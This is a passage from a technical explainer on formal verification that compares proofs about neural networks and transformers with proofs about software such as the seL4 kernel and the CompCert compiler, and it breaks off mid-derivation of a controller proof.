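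Verification is faster when there are fewer neurons to split on. *SART* (2026) rewrites the ReLU in mixed-integer programming so that fewer unstable neurons need their own yes-or-no variable. In its experiments, this reduced the timeout rate by 7% to 22% and verification time by 34% to 58% compared with MIPVerify, an established tool of the same kind. These gains are useful but don't change the exponential growth.

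Training also affects the number of unstable neurons. Ladner and colleagues report timeouts for pairs of networks that differ only in width. When the training allowed for pixel changes of up to 2/255, the wider network had 1,433 timeouts out of 10,000, compared with 658 for the narrower one. When it allowed for changes of up to 8/255, the two networks had almost the same number, 132 and 134. Training for larger changes probably pushes more neurons firmly to one side of zero, so extra width adds fewer timeouts. However, networks trained this way also classify far fewer images correctly.

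The number of inputs can matter more in verification than the number of parameters. The two-level lattice networks have up to 67 million parameters, many of them zero, but only two inputs. Input splitting works well there, and five tools settled all 32 queries. With 3,072 inputs, halving each input's range once would produce 2³⁰⁷² boxes, so input splitting is impractical unless a few inputs matter much more than the rest.

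Increasing the perturbation size makes a query harder at first, because a larger box loosens the triangle relaxation and makes more neurons unstable. Once the box is large enough to contain a real counterexample, the query often becomes easy again, because a gradient search can find the counterexample in about a second. The hardest queries tend to lie in between, where the property holds by a small margin or fails only on inputs that are hard to find.

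The type of nonlinearity also affects how hard a network is to verify. The traffic-sign networks use a step function that returns −1 for a negative sum and 1 for a positive one. If a ReLU's sum ranges from −0.001 to 0.001, its output varies by only 0.001. Over the same range, the step function's output can be −1 or 1, so shrinking the box doesn't narrow the output range until the sum stops crossing zero. No tool proved any of the 45 traffic-sign queries, and all 36 that α,β-CROWN settled were counterexamples.

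### Attention

Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, contain an operation that is harder to bound than a ReLU. A transformer divides its input into pieces, such as parts of words or patches of an image, and represents each piece by a list of numbers. An attention layer then mixes information between the pieces. For each piece, it computes a score sⱼ for every piece j, turns the scores into weights, and takes a weighted average of values vⱼ:

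- wⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + …)
- output = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …

The first line is the softmax function, which makes the weights positive and makes them add up to 1. Suppose two pieces both have the value 10, and each weight can lie anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7. The output is always 10 because the weights add up to 1, but interval bounds treat the weights as independent and allow anything from 0.3 × 10 + 0.3 × 10 = 6 to 0.7 × 10 + 0.7 × 10 = 14. In a real transformer the values also vary with the input, so the verifier has to bound the product of two uncertain quantities. In an ordinary ReLU network it only has to bound an uncertain quantity times a fixed weight.

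Splitting is also less effective here because the softmax, unlike a ReLU, is curved everywhere, so each split reduces the error without removing it. Ordinary zonotopes represent this curvature imprecisely too. *Scaling Hybrid Constrained Zonotopes with Optimisation* (Winninger, Urban and Wei, 2025) uses an extended kind that can represent the softmax more precisely. Computing limits from such sets previously required a mixed-integer solver, whose running time can grow exponentially. Winninger and colleagues try to avoid needing one by using Lagrangian duality, the theory behind β-CROWN's multipliers.

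The two vision transformers in the competition have about 2,000 times fewer parameters than VGG-16. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the benchmark, gave them only two or three layers, with three attention operations side by side in each, and replaced their usual normalisation step with one that is easier to verify. The networks classify about 60% of test images correctly. The queries allow each pixel to change by 1/255, a single grey level, and exclude images that a simple method could already verify. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 queries in the time allowed, Vibecheck 111, PyRAT 70 and NeuralSAT 63.

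The results also list proofs of all 200 by a tool named ACT, but there are reasons to doubt them. ACT proved only 35 of the CIFAR-100 queries, while α,β-CROWN proved 127, and ACT gave wrong answers on two other benchmarks. The proposers had also removed nearly every image for which an attack finds a counterexample, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore not reveal unsound verifiers.

### Language models

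The competition benchmark that comes closest to a chatbot's behaviour is safeNLP, the one with the 4,000-parameter sentence classifiers. One classifier detects when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, and the other deals with medical questions. An existing language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The proposers reworded each sentence in several ways, took the smallest box containing the resulting lists, and asked whether the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box.

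α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 1,080 queries, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. A counterexample here is a list of numbers, and there may be no sentence that produces it. A proof, in turn, covers only rewordings that land inside the box. It also leaves out the language model that produces the numbers, which is by far the larger network.

Other researchers work on the language models themselves. In *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025), Chen, Ladner and colleagues develop formal fairness certificates and treat replacing words with synonyms as the main threat. Ladner and colleagues cite ZonoGPT, a project on GPT models by the developers of NeuralSAT. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies the CORA verifier to language models, enclosing each layer's output in a zonotope. It notes that verifiers usually give up completeness to handle large networks.

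*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) covers all of GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. It checks whether the model's top-ranked next token, a word or part of a word, stays ahead of the 50,256 alternatives when the numbers representing the input text change slightly. For changes of up to 0.002, the method certified 40% of 50 samples. Changes this small probably don't turn the input into any other text, so the result concerns numerical stability more than wording.

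The method also does not give a proof in the strict sense. It multiplies its error estimate by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, it certified 54% of the samples, but some certificates were wrong. With a factor of 2, no errors appeared in 450 checks on GPT-2 and a smaller model. This is good evidence that a factor of 2 is large enough, but a sound verifier would need an argument that covers every case.

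A guarantee for all texts is much further away. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes that a verifier limited to querying a model may have to try every input in the worst case. GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 10⁹⁴ sequences of 20 tokens. Verifiers that read the weights avoid this limit, but they still need a compact description of the inputs and bounds that stay tight over all of them. The paper therefore recommends restricting the inputs to sets with a formal structure, such as all texts that match a given pattern.

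It also gives reasons to doubt Lipschitz constraints, which limit how much each layer can magnify a change in its input. These limits multiply, so if each of 12 layers can at most double a change, the guarantee for the whole network still allows a factor of 4,096. Tighter limits prevent attention from focusing sharply on the relevant words, and transformers need that focus to perform well.

The GPT-2 result covers one next token, for one text at a time. A deployed assistant writes hundreds of tokens, each dependent on those before it, in reply to text that nobody has seen in advance. To prove that the assistant never recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine, a verifier would have to cover every way of asking and every reply the assistant could give, and someone would have to define a dangerous recommendation mathematically.

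## How is a whole software system verified?

Unlike a feed-forward network, an ordinary program usually contains loops, which can repeat a different number of times depending on the input. Such programs can still be verified because a programmer who writes a loop normally has a reason to think it works, and can often state that reason in a line of algebra.

### Checking a loop

The following finished program divides x by y through repeated subtraction. It leaves the quotient in q and the remainder in r:

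```
q := 0
r := x
while r ≥ y do
    r := r − y
    q := q + 1
```

For x = 17 and y = 5, the values of q and r go from 0 and 17 to 1 and 12, then 2 and 7, and finally 3 and 2. The loop stops there because 2 is less than 5. The specification is:

- precondition: x and y are integers, with x ≥ 0 and y > 0
- postcondition: x = q·y + r and 0 ≤ r < y

In 1969, the computer scientist Tony Hoare published rules for proving claims of this kind. A Hoare triple, {P} C {Q}, means that if P holds before the program C runs, and C finishes, then Q holds afterwards. For an assignment, we work backwards from Q, replacing the variable with the assignment's right-hand side. For example, for r ≥ 0 to hold after r := r − y, r − y ≥ 0 must hold before it. A computer can apply this rule to any sequence of assignments.

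A loop also needs a loop invariant, which is a statement that holds before the loop and after each pass through it. Here it is:

x = q·y + r and r ≥ 0

In the example, 17 equals 0·5 + 17, 1·5 + 12, 2·5 + 7 and 3·5 + 2. The proof consists of three obligations:

1. Start: q is 0 and r is x, so the invariant becomes x = 0·y + x and x ≥ 0. The equation is trivial, and the rest is in the precondition.
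2. Each pass: we may assume the invariant and r ≥ y, since the loop would otherwise have stopped. Substituting backwards through both assignments gives x = (q + 1)·y + (r − y) and r − y ≥ 0. The equation simplifies to x = q·y + r, which we assumed, and the inequality is the loop's own test.
3. Exit: the invariant still holds, and r < y because the test has failed. Together they give the postcondition.

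By induction, this covers any number of passes. But none of the three steps used y > 0. If y is 0, the program subtracts zero for ever, and the triple is still true because it only concerns runs that finish. Termination needs a separate argument, which usually relies on a quantity that falls on every pass and cannot fall for ever. Here, because y ≥ 1, r falls by at least 1 on each pass. It never goes below 0, so the loop makes at most x passes.

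The invariant also rules out the kind of overflow that broke the Java absolute-value function. Both q and r stay between 0 and x, so if x fits in 32 bits, they do too.

Finding the invariant is the creative part. The statement r ≥ 0 alone meets the first two obligations, but on exit it establishes only 0 ≤ r < y, which does not involve x. An invariant must be strong enough to imply the postcondition on exit and still remain true after every pass through the loop.

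### Contracts between functions

Suppose the program becomes a function, divide(x, y), with the precondition and postcondition as its contract. Another function converts t minutes after midnight into a clock time by calling divide(t, 60). To verify this caller, we show that t ≥ 0 and 60 > 0. We may then assume, without examining the loop in divide, that t = 60·q + r and 0 ≤ r < 60, so r is a valid number of minutes. If someone later replaces repeated subtraction with faster long division, we only need to prove that the new body satisfies the contract, and the callers' proofs remain valid.

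Built-in operations also have contracts. Division, for example, requires a nonzero divisor. *seL4* (Klein et al., 2010), a paper about a verified operating-system kernel, gives a fragment of C that computes x/y if x < y and y/x otherwise. Two tests, one with x = 4 and y = 2 and the other with x = 8 and y = 16, together run every line without an error. A verifier has to show that y is not zero whenever x < y, but it cannot, because x = −1 and y = 0 is a counterexample. The other branch fails at x = 0 and y = −1.

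Contracts work less well when functions share data. For example, a kernel keeps a list, linked in both directions, of the threads (running strands of a program) that are waiting for the processor. An invariant might require that every back link point to the right thread. Any function that writes to memory through a pointer could break that list, so the proof has to show that no function in the kernel breaks it. Klein's team spent 80% of the effort in the larger part of their proof on establishing invariants.

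Heiser (2026), in an article also titled *seL4*, cites evidence that verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size. Splitting a specification of size n into k equal modules would then reduce the effort from n² to k(n/k)² = n²/k, so using ten modules would cut the effort to a tenth. Heiser, one of seL4's developers, calls this highly optimistic. The modules' specifications would add up to more than the original, and the functions of a very small kernel depend on each other too much to separate cleanly.

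### Automatic and interactive proof

An SMT solver can settle many routine obligations. For the second obligation above, it searches for integers that satisfy the invariant and the loop test but violate the invariant after one pass through the loop. If it shows that none exist, the obligation holds. If it stops without an answer, an engineer can add an assertion stating an intermediate fact, which the solver may be able to prove first and then use to prove the obligation.

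For harder obligations, people write the proof themselves in a proof assistant, software that checks every step. This takes far more work, but it isn't limited to proofs a solver can find alone. Trust in the proof then depends mainly on a small checking program. Klein and colleagues estimate that a completely independent checker could be written in a few hundred lines of code.

Other automatic methods need less help from the programmer. Model checking explores every state that a system, or a simplified model of it, can reach, and if it finds a violation, returns the steps that lead to it. Abstract interpretation runs a program on descriptions of its values, such as ranges, much as interval bounds do for a network. These descriptions are approximate, so it may raise false alarms. Tools of both kinds compete every year in the Competition on Software Verification. *Evaluating Software Verifiers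 for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) reports on 61 verifiers for C and 11 for Java. The C benchmark had 36,402 tasks, about ten times as many as that year's neural network competition. The tasks cover six general properties, such as freedom from integer overflow and correct use of memory. Most of these apply to any program, so checking them does not require specifying what the program is for.

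The software verification contest penalises unsound answers almost exactly as the neural network contest does. *Improvements in Software Verification and Witness Validation* (Beyer and Strejček, 2025) reports that a correct proof earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 32. For many tasks, the verifier must also supply a witness, such as a loop invariant or a failing run, which a separate tool checks. Each verifier gets 15 minutes of processor time per task.

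The competition also includes industrial code. The organisers' collection of tasks from Intel's TDX Module, which isolates virtual machines on a server, grew from 146 in 2025 to 836 in 2026.

### seL4: from a specification to C code

A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with full control of the hardware. Nothing protects the machine from a fault in the kernel, so any bug there can do unlimited damage. A microkernel reduces this risk by keeping only the essentials in the kernel and running everything else, including device drivers and file systems, as ordinary programs. The seL4 microkernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly code when its developers finished the proof in July 2009. Mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines.

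Klein and colleagues proved functional correctness, which means that the C code always behaves as the specification describes. They used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL and described the kernel at three levels. The task of choosing which thread runs next shows the difference:

| Level | How it describes the choice of the next thread |
|---|---|
| Abstract specification | Any runnable thread, or the idle thread |
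| Executable specification | A search through queues that takes the highest priority first, and takes turns within a priority |
| C code | The same search with pointers, arrays and packed bits |

Refinement means replacing a specification or program with a more concrete one that keeps every guarantee. It is proved step by step, using a relation that defines when a concrete state s corresponds to an abstract state σ. If s and σ correspond, and the code can go from s to s′, then the specification must be able to go from σ to some σ′ that corresponds to s′.

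In a simplified version of the example, the abstract state contains a set of waiting threads, {A, B, C}, and the code keeps them in a queue in the order B, A, C. The two states correspond if the queue holds exactly the threads in the set. The code removes the first thread, B. The specification allows any thread in the set to be removed, and after B is removed from both, the queue A, C still corresponds to the set {A, C}. If a bug made the code run a deleted thread D, no step of the specification would match, and the proof would fail.

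The team proved that the executable specification refines the abstract one and that the C code refines the executable one, so the C code also refines the abstract specification. Any property proved about the abstract specification in Hoare logic therefore holds for the C code too. For example, the team proved on the specification that every kernel call terminates, and did not have to repeat the proof for the C code.

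In the model, user programs can make any change to the memory they can access, so the theorem covers malicious programs as well as faulty ones. It also implies that the kernel never writes past the end of an array, follows a null pointer or divides by zero. Automatic tools typically check these properties one at a time.

### What the seL4 proof cost

| Item | Size or effort |
|---|---|
| C code covered by the proof | 7,500 lines |
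| Proof, including libraries | 200,000 lines |
| Specifications, prototype and C code | 30 person-months |
| Proof work specific to seL4 | 11 person-years |
| Reusable proof tools and libraries | 9 person-years |

The seL4 proof has about 27 lines for each verified line of C. *Proof Statistics*, by Trustworthy Systems, the research group that created seL4, gives its printed length as about 3,500 pages. Klein and colleagues expected a similar project to need only six person-years for the proof and eight in total. That total is twice what a standard cost model predicts for an ordinary kernel of this size. Heiser adds that the original project took no more effort than developing high-assurance code by traditional methods. These comparisons come from seL4's own developers, and the six person-years was a forecast.

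The first refinement proof led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the executable one, and about half of these corrected bugs in the algorithms or the design. The second uncovered 160 bugs in the C code, of which testing, early use and static analysis had found only 16. Most were typing errors, misreadings of the specification or forgotten updates, but many could have crashed the kernel or let an attacker in.

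The seL4 team developed the kernel alongside its proof, although people often cite it as the model of post-hoc verification. The developers wrote a prototype in Haskell, which is easy to reason about, and revised it with the people doing the proof. In the kernel itself, they avoided `goto`, calls through function pointers and pointers to local variables. The kernel ignores interrupts except at a few chosen points, so it never has to handle two things at once. Klein and colleagues describe the freedom to rearrange the code as essential to finishing on time. Verifying an existing kernel of the same size, written without such restrictions, would probably have taken much more work.

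### Assumptions and later proofs

The 2009 proof assumed that the C compiler, the assembly code, the hardware and 1,200 lines of start-up code were correct. Researchers later removed the assumption about the compiler for some configurations, using automatic tools to prove that the compiled machine code agrees with the meaning that the proof gives to the C code. In 2021, RISC-V International, the organisation behind an open processor design, announced this result for its 64-bit architecture, the first 64-bit architecture to have it.

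Functional correctness does not ensure that the specification is a good one. Further proofs therefore establish that the kernel can enforce three security properties:

- integrity: a program cannot change data without authorisation
- availability: a program cannot interfere with another's access to resources
- confidentiality: a program cannot learn information without authorisation

NICTA (2013), the Australian institute where the team then worked, presented a confidentiality theorem for the kernel's C code, which was by then 8,830 lines long. The theorem doesn't cover timing channels, through which a program can infer a secret from how long an operation takes.

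The seL4 Foundation, which coordinates the kernel's development, lists the remaining assumptions in *What the Proofs Assume*. They concern about 340 lines of assembly code on Arm processors, the start-up code, the management of caches, and devices that write to memory directly. Part of the argument about virtual memory, which separates programs' memory, also depends on people having listed all the necessary conditions. The Foundation argues that reviewing this short list is far easier than reviewing the whole kernel.

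Heiser puts the proofs at well over a million lines in total in 2026. seL4 gained two major proofs that summer. One establishes functional correctness on RISC-V for the version of seL4 that supports mixed-criticality systems, in which safety-critical tasks share a processor with less important ones. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes the equivalent proof for 64-bit Arm as still in progress. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* reports the other, a proof of confidentiality for the ordinary version on 64-bit Arm.

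No proof yet covers a kernel that runs on several processor cores, although most computers now have more than one. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports no functional correctness defects in verified code since 2009, though developers have found defects in every class of code the proofs don't cover.

### What a verified compiler guarantees

A different approach to the compiler problem is to verify the compiler itself. Xavier Leroy, a French computer scientist, led the development of CompCert, an optimising C compiler, and proved it correct in the proof assistant Rocq, then called Coq. Roughly, the theorem is that if CompCert translates a source program S into a machine program M, and S never does anything that the C language leaves undefined, then every observable behaviour of M is one that S allows.

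A program's observable behaviour is its inputs and outputs, in order, and whether it finishes or runs forever. Speed and memory use are not part of it. The compiler may therefore delete an unused calculation but not swap two lines of printed text.

A C program can allow more than one behavior because C leaves some choices open. If f and g each print a line, the expression f() + g() may print the lines in either order. The machine program only has to print them in one of these orders, just as seL4's C code only has to choose one of the threads that its specification permits. CompCert translates in several passes. Its proof shows that the output of each pass behaves as the input does, so the results combine like the two seL4 refinements.

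The theorem means that anything proved about the observable behaviour of S also holds for M. It does not make the source program correct, so if S gives a wrong answer, M gives the same one. If S reads past the end of an array, the guarantee no longer applies.

The seL4 Foundation quotes an independent study that tested C compilers on randomly generated programs. After about six years of processor time, the 2011 development version of CompCert was the only compiler tested for which the researchers had found no wrong code. The seL4 project itself uses GCC, a mainstream compiler, and checks each compiled kernel separately. CompCert's developers proved their theorem once, for every program it can compile, but users have to switch from their usual compiler.

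### Verifying some parts and isolating the others

A usable system needs far more than a kernel. seL4 has no file system or network software, and its only device driver is for a timer. Nobody has verified all the software on a typical computer, but that may be unnecessary if the kernel isolates programs from each other. A designer can then verify the components that matter most and confine the rest.

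LionsOS, an operating system that Heiser's group builds on seL4, divides these services into small isolated modules, most with fewer than 500 lines of code. Its driver for one network controller has 569 lines, compared with 4,775 in Linux. It can also run an unmodified Linux driver inside a virtual machine, and Heiser argues that the kernel prevents a failure in that driver from damaging anything else. However, this protection relies on hardware that restricts which memory a device can write to, and the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* notes that no verified configuration takes that hardware into account. The isolation theorems also require a correct initial set-up, in which no isolated component has write access to another.

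Automatic tools work well on small modules. In *Verifying the seL4 Microkit*, Weibel, Kocsis and colleagues (2024) used push-button methods to prove the functional correctness of a small library for building systems on seL4. Existing code is harder to verify, but it is what most companies have. In the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026), Michal Podhradsky of the research company Galois describes verifying a network driver for a deployed system. His team had little time or money, so they kept the existing C driver and wrote specifications for its functions. They also had to reconstruct a model of the network device from its datasheet and replace the calls to seL4 with stand-ins that had minimal specifications. Another speaker at the summit, Liam Murphy, warns that datasheets are often wrong or incomplete.

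According to Heiser, the Chinese carmaker NIO has shipped seL4 in electric cars since 2024. At a hacking conference in 2021, the US defence research agency DARPA invited participants to take over a drone that ran on seL4, and nobody succeeded. This is encouraging but weak evidence of seL4's security, because attackers at a conference have limited time.

### Keeping a proof valid

Software changes constantly, and a change can break a proof even if the new code is correct. Klein and colleagues recorded what this cost them:

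| Change to the kernel | Cost of repairing the proof |
|---|---|
| A local optimisation that doesn't alter visible behaviour | Low, roughly in proportion to the change |
| A new system call that combines existing ones, written in a day | Less than one person-week |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces, written in several person-months | 1.5 to 2 person-years |
| A faster way for one program to reply to another, affecting less than 5% of the code | About one person-year |

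The size of a change does not reliably predict how much effort it takes to verify. The last change was small, but it violated invariants about access rights on which much of the existing proof relied, and repairing the proof took 17% of the original effort. Similarly, if we allowed r to become negative in the division example, we would break the invariant and have to reconsider every obligation.

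Verifying a large change can take years, as it did for the mixed-criticality version of seL4. Heiser cites a 2018 paper for its design, and the first functional correctness proof came in 2026. Lack of money caused part of the delay. In *Progress on MCS verification thanks to XCalibyte donation*, the seL4 Foundation says a member company paid for the framework for theorems about some 500 C functions, and asks for more money to complete the work. Users who needed the new features before 2026 had to use an unverified kernel.

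A proof can also fail even if the program hasn't changed. In *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI*, Ochem (2026) describes code for copying memory that he had proved correct seven years earlier in SPARK, a language for high-integrity software. The latest version of the prover could no longer prove it, because automatic provers search for proofs using rules of thumb that change between versions. He expected the repair to take several days, but an AI agent did it in about an hour with a few hints. Ochem is an executive at AdaCore, which sells SPARK tools, so this is a favourable example, but he has no obvious reason to exaggerate how fragile the old proof was.

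On the other hand, developers can see from a failed proof which guarantees a change has put in doubt, whereas tests may not reveal the problem. Klein and colleagues also point out that developers no longer have to spend time fixing implementation bugs in the verified code.

### Why most software is still unverified

The most obvious reason most software is not verified is the effort it would take. At eight person-years for 8,700 lines, verifying a system of ten million lines would take about 9,000 person-years, even if effort grew only in proportion to size. If effort grows with the square of the specification's size, the total would be far higher. Heiser himself thinks the effort behind seL4 is justified only because so many systems can reuse the kernel. Most programs have fewer uses, and their developers can easily fix a typical bug with an update.

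Many programs also lack a stable specification. Kernels and compilers have interfaces that other software depends on, so their intended behaviour is fairly precise and changes slowly. But the owner of a shopping website may want it to behave differently next month. Each such change means revising the formal requirements, which Meyer points out are as hard to write as programs.

Skills are also scarce. According to Heiser, most successful seL4 products were built either in close collaboration with its creators or by companies that hired several graduates of his university. Martin Dehnel-Wild of Kry10, which sells an operating system based on seL4, blames the field itself. In the seL4 Foundation's summit abstracts, he cites a history of exaggerated promises, tools that are painful to use and rarely work together, and researchers who stay in the laboratory instead of supporting customers.

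Regulation has given companies little reason to bear these costs. According to the abstract for a panel at the same summit, authorities won't require formal verification until the tools and services mature, and companies won't invest in them until a requirement creates a market. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which applies in full from December 2027, could change this a little. June Andronick, who works at the verification company Proofcraft and the seL4 Foundation, found that the draft standard for operating systems omitted formal verification. A company with a verified kernel would have had to provide additional, weaker evidence, such as the results of a code analysis tool, to show compliance. The drafters have accepted her three proposals to recognise proofs of functional correctness, integrity and confidentiality, but have not yet finalised the text.

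## Why does a proof about a network cover less than a proof about a software system?

The seL4 proof covers every call that any program can make to the kernel, whereas a proof about an image classifier usually covers small changes to a single picture. Faster verifiers would reduce this difference somewhat, but most of it exists because people can specify the correct behavior of a kernel more completely than that of an image classifier.

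| | Trained network | Software system |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Usually robustness around chosen examples, or limits on the outputs of a controller | Can describe everything the program is supposed to do |
| Structure | Layers of weights that have no separate purpose | Functions with contracts, loops with invariants |
| Automation | A tool settles the query alone or runs out of time | Automatic for simple properties, but large proofs of full correctness have needed experts |
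| Decidability | ReLU networks: always decidable, though sometimes slowly. Idealised transformers: undecidable | Undecidable in general |
| Surroundings | Someone has to relate lists of numbers to the world | The specification often describes the program's own data |

### Nobody can define a pedestrian

A pedestrian detector, like a network that recognises cats, has no full specification because nobody can define its task mathematically. According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025), a specification would ideally cover the data manifold, which is the set of inputs the network will meet in use. In most cases this set has no precise definition either, so specifications usually cover a small region around each training example instead.

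A network can pass this kind of check and still be useless. For example, a network might average the brightness of all pixels, on a scale from 0 to 1, and answer "pedestrian" if the average is below 0.5. If the training photographs of pedestrians were all taken at dusk, each with an average of 0.3, and those of empty roads at noon, each with an average of 0.7, the network classifies every one correctly. Changing every pixel by up to 0.1 moves the average by at most 0.1, so the answers stay the same, and a verifier can prove that the network is robust around every example. But the network misses pedestrians at noon and reports them on empty roads at night, and changing the pixels by up to 0.1 doesn't correct these errors either.

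Running the network on a labelled photograph of a pedestrian at noon would expose the flaw without any proof.

Demanding robustness everywhere doesn't help either. Any classifier that uses two labels puts some nearly identical images on opposite sides of the boundary between them, so only a network that always gives the same answer would pass. Cordeiro and colleagues mention a weaker requirement, confidence-based robustness, which allows the answer to change for inputs close to the boundary. The brightness network also meets this requirement if we count it as confident whenever the average is more than 0.1 from 0.5.

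Perception tasks are hard to specify fully, whether or not a neural network performs them. The engineers who designed the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance software could write down properties for its network because each of the five inputs is a physical quantity, such as a distance or an angle. One property requires that the network never advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. A hand-written pedestrian detector would lack a full specification for the same reason as a trained one.

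### Layers without contracts

A function in a program usually has a purpose that a contract can state, as the contract for divide(x, y) does. A layer of a network can formally have a contract too, since a verifier can compute bounds such as "if the input lies in this box, neuron 17 of the third layer lies between −0.4 and 2.1." But such a bound holds only for that box and doesn't correspond to anything that anybody intended, and the verifier has to compute it again after retraining. Separate ranges for each neuron also lose the relations between neurons, which is why interval bounds were so loose.

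In *Vehicle*, a paper about a specification language of that name, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues call networks "semantically non-compositional". They argue that proof assistants, which excel at modular reasoning, are therefore poorly suited to proofs about networks. By their account, the largest network verified entirely in a proof assistant has a few hundred neurons, whereas specialised solvers can prove properties of networks with up to millions of neurons.

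Modular reasoning works if we treat the whole network as one module. In assume-guarantee reasoning, we prove that a component guarantees G as long as its surroundings satisfy A, and then verify the rest of the system using only A and G. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023) applies compositional proof to systems that a network controls. An inductive invariant is like a loop invariant, but for a whole system. The contract, A and G, describes the network as a whole, so nobody has to interpret its individual layers.

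### Networks are easier to check automatically

Once someone has chosen the network, the property and the time limit, a network verifier runs without further human input. In the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues required every team to supply scripts that install and run its tool unattended. The seL4 proof took years of expert work, partly because people had to find its invariants. If developers retrain a network, they can run the verifier again, whereas repairing the proof after even a small change to seL4 could take a long time.

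This comparison is slightly biased toward networks, because local robustness is a simple property, and software verifiers also automatically check simple properties such as freedom from overflow. Automatic verification is still an advantage for anyone who retrains a network every week.

Writing the query down has been needlessly hard. The standard format, VNN-LIB, could not refer to an image as a whole. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that a robustness property that takes one line of mathematics therefore took a couple of thousand lines in this format. A query could also refer to only one network, so users could not ask, for example, whether a compressed network always gives the same label as the original. VNN-LIB 2.0, which Ladner and colleagues introduced in the 2026 competition, has a formal grammar and allows several networks in one specification.

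### Which questions have an algorithm

Many questions about programs are undecidable, which means that no algorithm can answer every instance correctly in a finite time. One example is whether a program meets the specification that it never prints the word "error". If we take any program P that prints nothing and add a line after it that prints "error", the new program meets the specification exactly if P runs forever. A verifier that always gave the right answer would therefore determine whether P halts, and Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program.

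ReLU networks avoid the problem because branch and bound has only finitely many cases to check. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) extends this to any piecewise linear activation function and shows that reachability remains in NP. An earlier version, *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), shows that reachability is NP-hard even for networks with one layer.

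A transformer can read texts of any length, so the number of cases becomes infinite again. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, studied encoders, which read a whole text and return a single answer. They asked whether an algorithm can tell if there is any text at all that a given encoder accepts. Many safety questions reduce to this one, because a rule fails exactly if the encoder accepts some text that breaks it. Their answers depend on the restrictions:

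| Restriction on the encoder | Is there a text that it accepts? |
|---|---|
| None, with detailed information about word positions | Undecidable |
| Precision that grows only with the logarithm of the text's length | Undecidable |
| A maximum length for the text | Decidable, but at least NP-hard |
| A fixed number of bits for every value | Decidable, but NEXPTIME-hard in general |

NEXPTIME is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time, and its hardest problems are provably harder than anything in NP.

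Even very simple transformers can be undecidable. Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025), in *The Counting Power of Transformers*, proved this for models with two attention layers, ordinary softmax and no information about word order. Such a model can still count words, and they showed that it can test any condition built from polynomials in those counts. For example, some transformer accepts exactly the texts with x copies of the letter a and y copies of b, where y is at least 1 and

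x² = 61y² + 1

The smallest solution is x = 1,766,319,049 and y = 226,153,980, so the shortest text that it accepts has about two billion letters. Testing would almost certainly never find such a text. This equation can be solved by a known method, but in 1970 the mathematician Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no algorithm can tell, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. A verifier that settled every question about these transformers would be such an algorithm, so no such verifier can exist.

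Limiting the precision makes the question decidable but not easy. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) proves that a fixed-precision transformer in which each attention step selects a single position can count up to about 2 to the power 2ᴺ, where N grows with the size of the model. For N = 10 that is 2¹⁰²⁴, which has 309 digits. The shortest text that the model accepts may have about that many symbols, so a counterexample could be too long to write down. Checking whether the model accepts any text, or whether two models accept the same texts, is EXPSPACE-complete, so the worst cases need an exponential amount of memory.

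With a limit on length and finite arithmetic, the problem is more like the one for ReLU networks. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) shows that it is co-NP-complete to prove that a transformer with two attention layers never gives a certain output. Co-NP-complete is the counterpart of NP-complete for proving that no counterexample exists.

A language model that writes out intermediate steps and reads them back behaves more like a program with a loop. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) proves that idealised models of this kind can carry out any computation, so questions about them are undecidable for the same reason as questions about programs.

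Undecidability doesn't explain why proofs about networks cover less than proofs about software. Every deployed model has a maximum input length and a fixed number of bits, so trying all inputs would in principle settle any question about one of its answers, just as it would for a program on a computer with finite memory. Undecidability also doesn't rule out sound verifiers that sometimes return "unknown", for either transformers or software.

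### From metres to input vectors

A proof about a neural network is a proof about lists of numbers, but people want to know, for example, whether a car stays on the road. Daggitt and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for the lack of a practical method for connecting the two.

A program that contains a network first encodes its data as numbers, then runs the network and decodes the result. Both papers split the proof about such a program into three statements:

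- The system is safe with *any* controller that has a certain property, stated in real units.
- Any network that has a corresponding property, stated in terms of its input and output numbers, gives such a controller once we add the encoding and decoding.
- The trained network has that property.

A proof assistant works well for proving the statement about the system, and a network verifier for proving the one about the trained network, but neither tool is good at connecting the two statements.

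Daggitt and colleagues work through a car on a straight road 6 metres wide, in a crosswind. In each time step, the wind speed changes by at most 1, and a sensor measures the car's distance from the centre line with an error of at most 0.25. From the current reading s₁ and the previous reading s₀, a network computes a change c in the car's sideways speed. The proof requires the following contract of the network:

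- precondition: s₀ and s₁ are both between −3.25 and 3.25
- postcondition: c + 2s₁ − s₀ is strictly between −1.25 and 1.25

To see why this is enough, let p₀ and p₁ be the last two true positions. If nothing changed, the car would repeat its last sideways movement, p₁ − p₀. The controller adds c to that, and the wind adds some d between −1 and 1, so the next position is

p₂ = 2p₁ − p₀ + c + d

Each position is a reading minus an error. With n₀ and n₁ for the errors, this becomes

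p₂ = (c + 2s₁ − s₀) + d − 2n₁ + n₀

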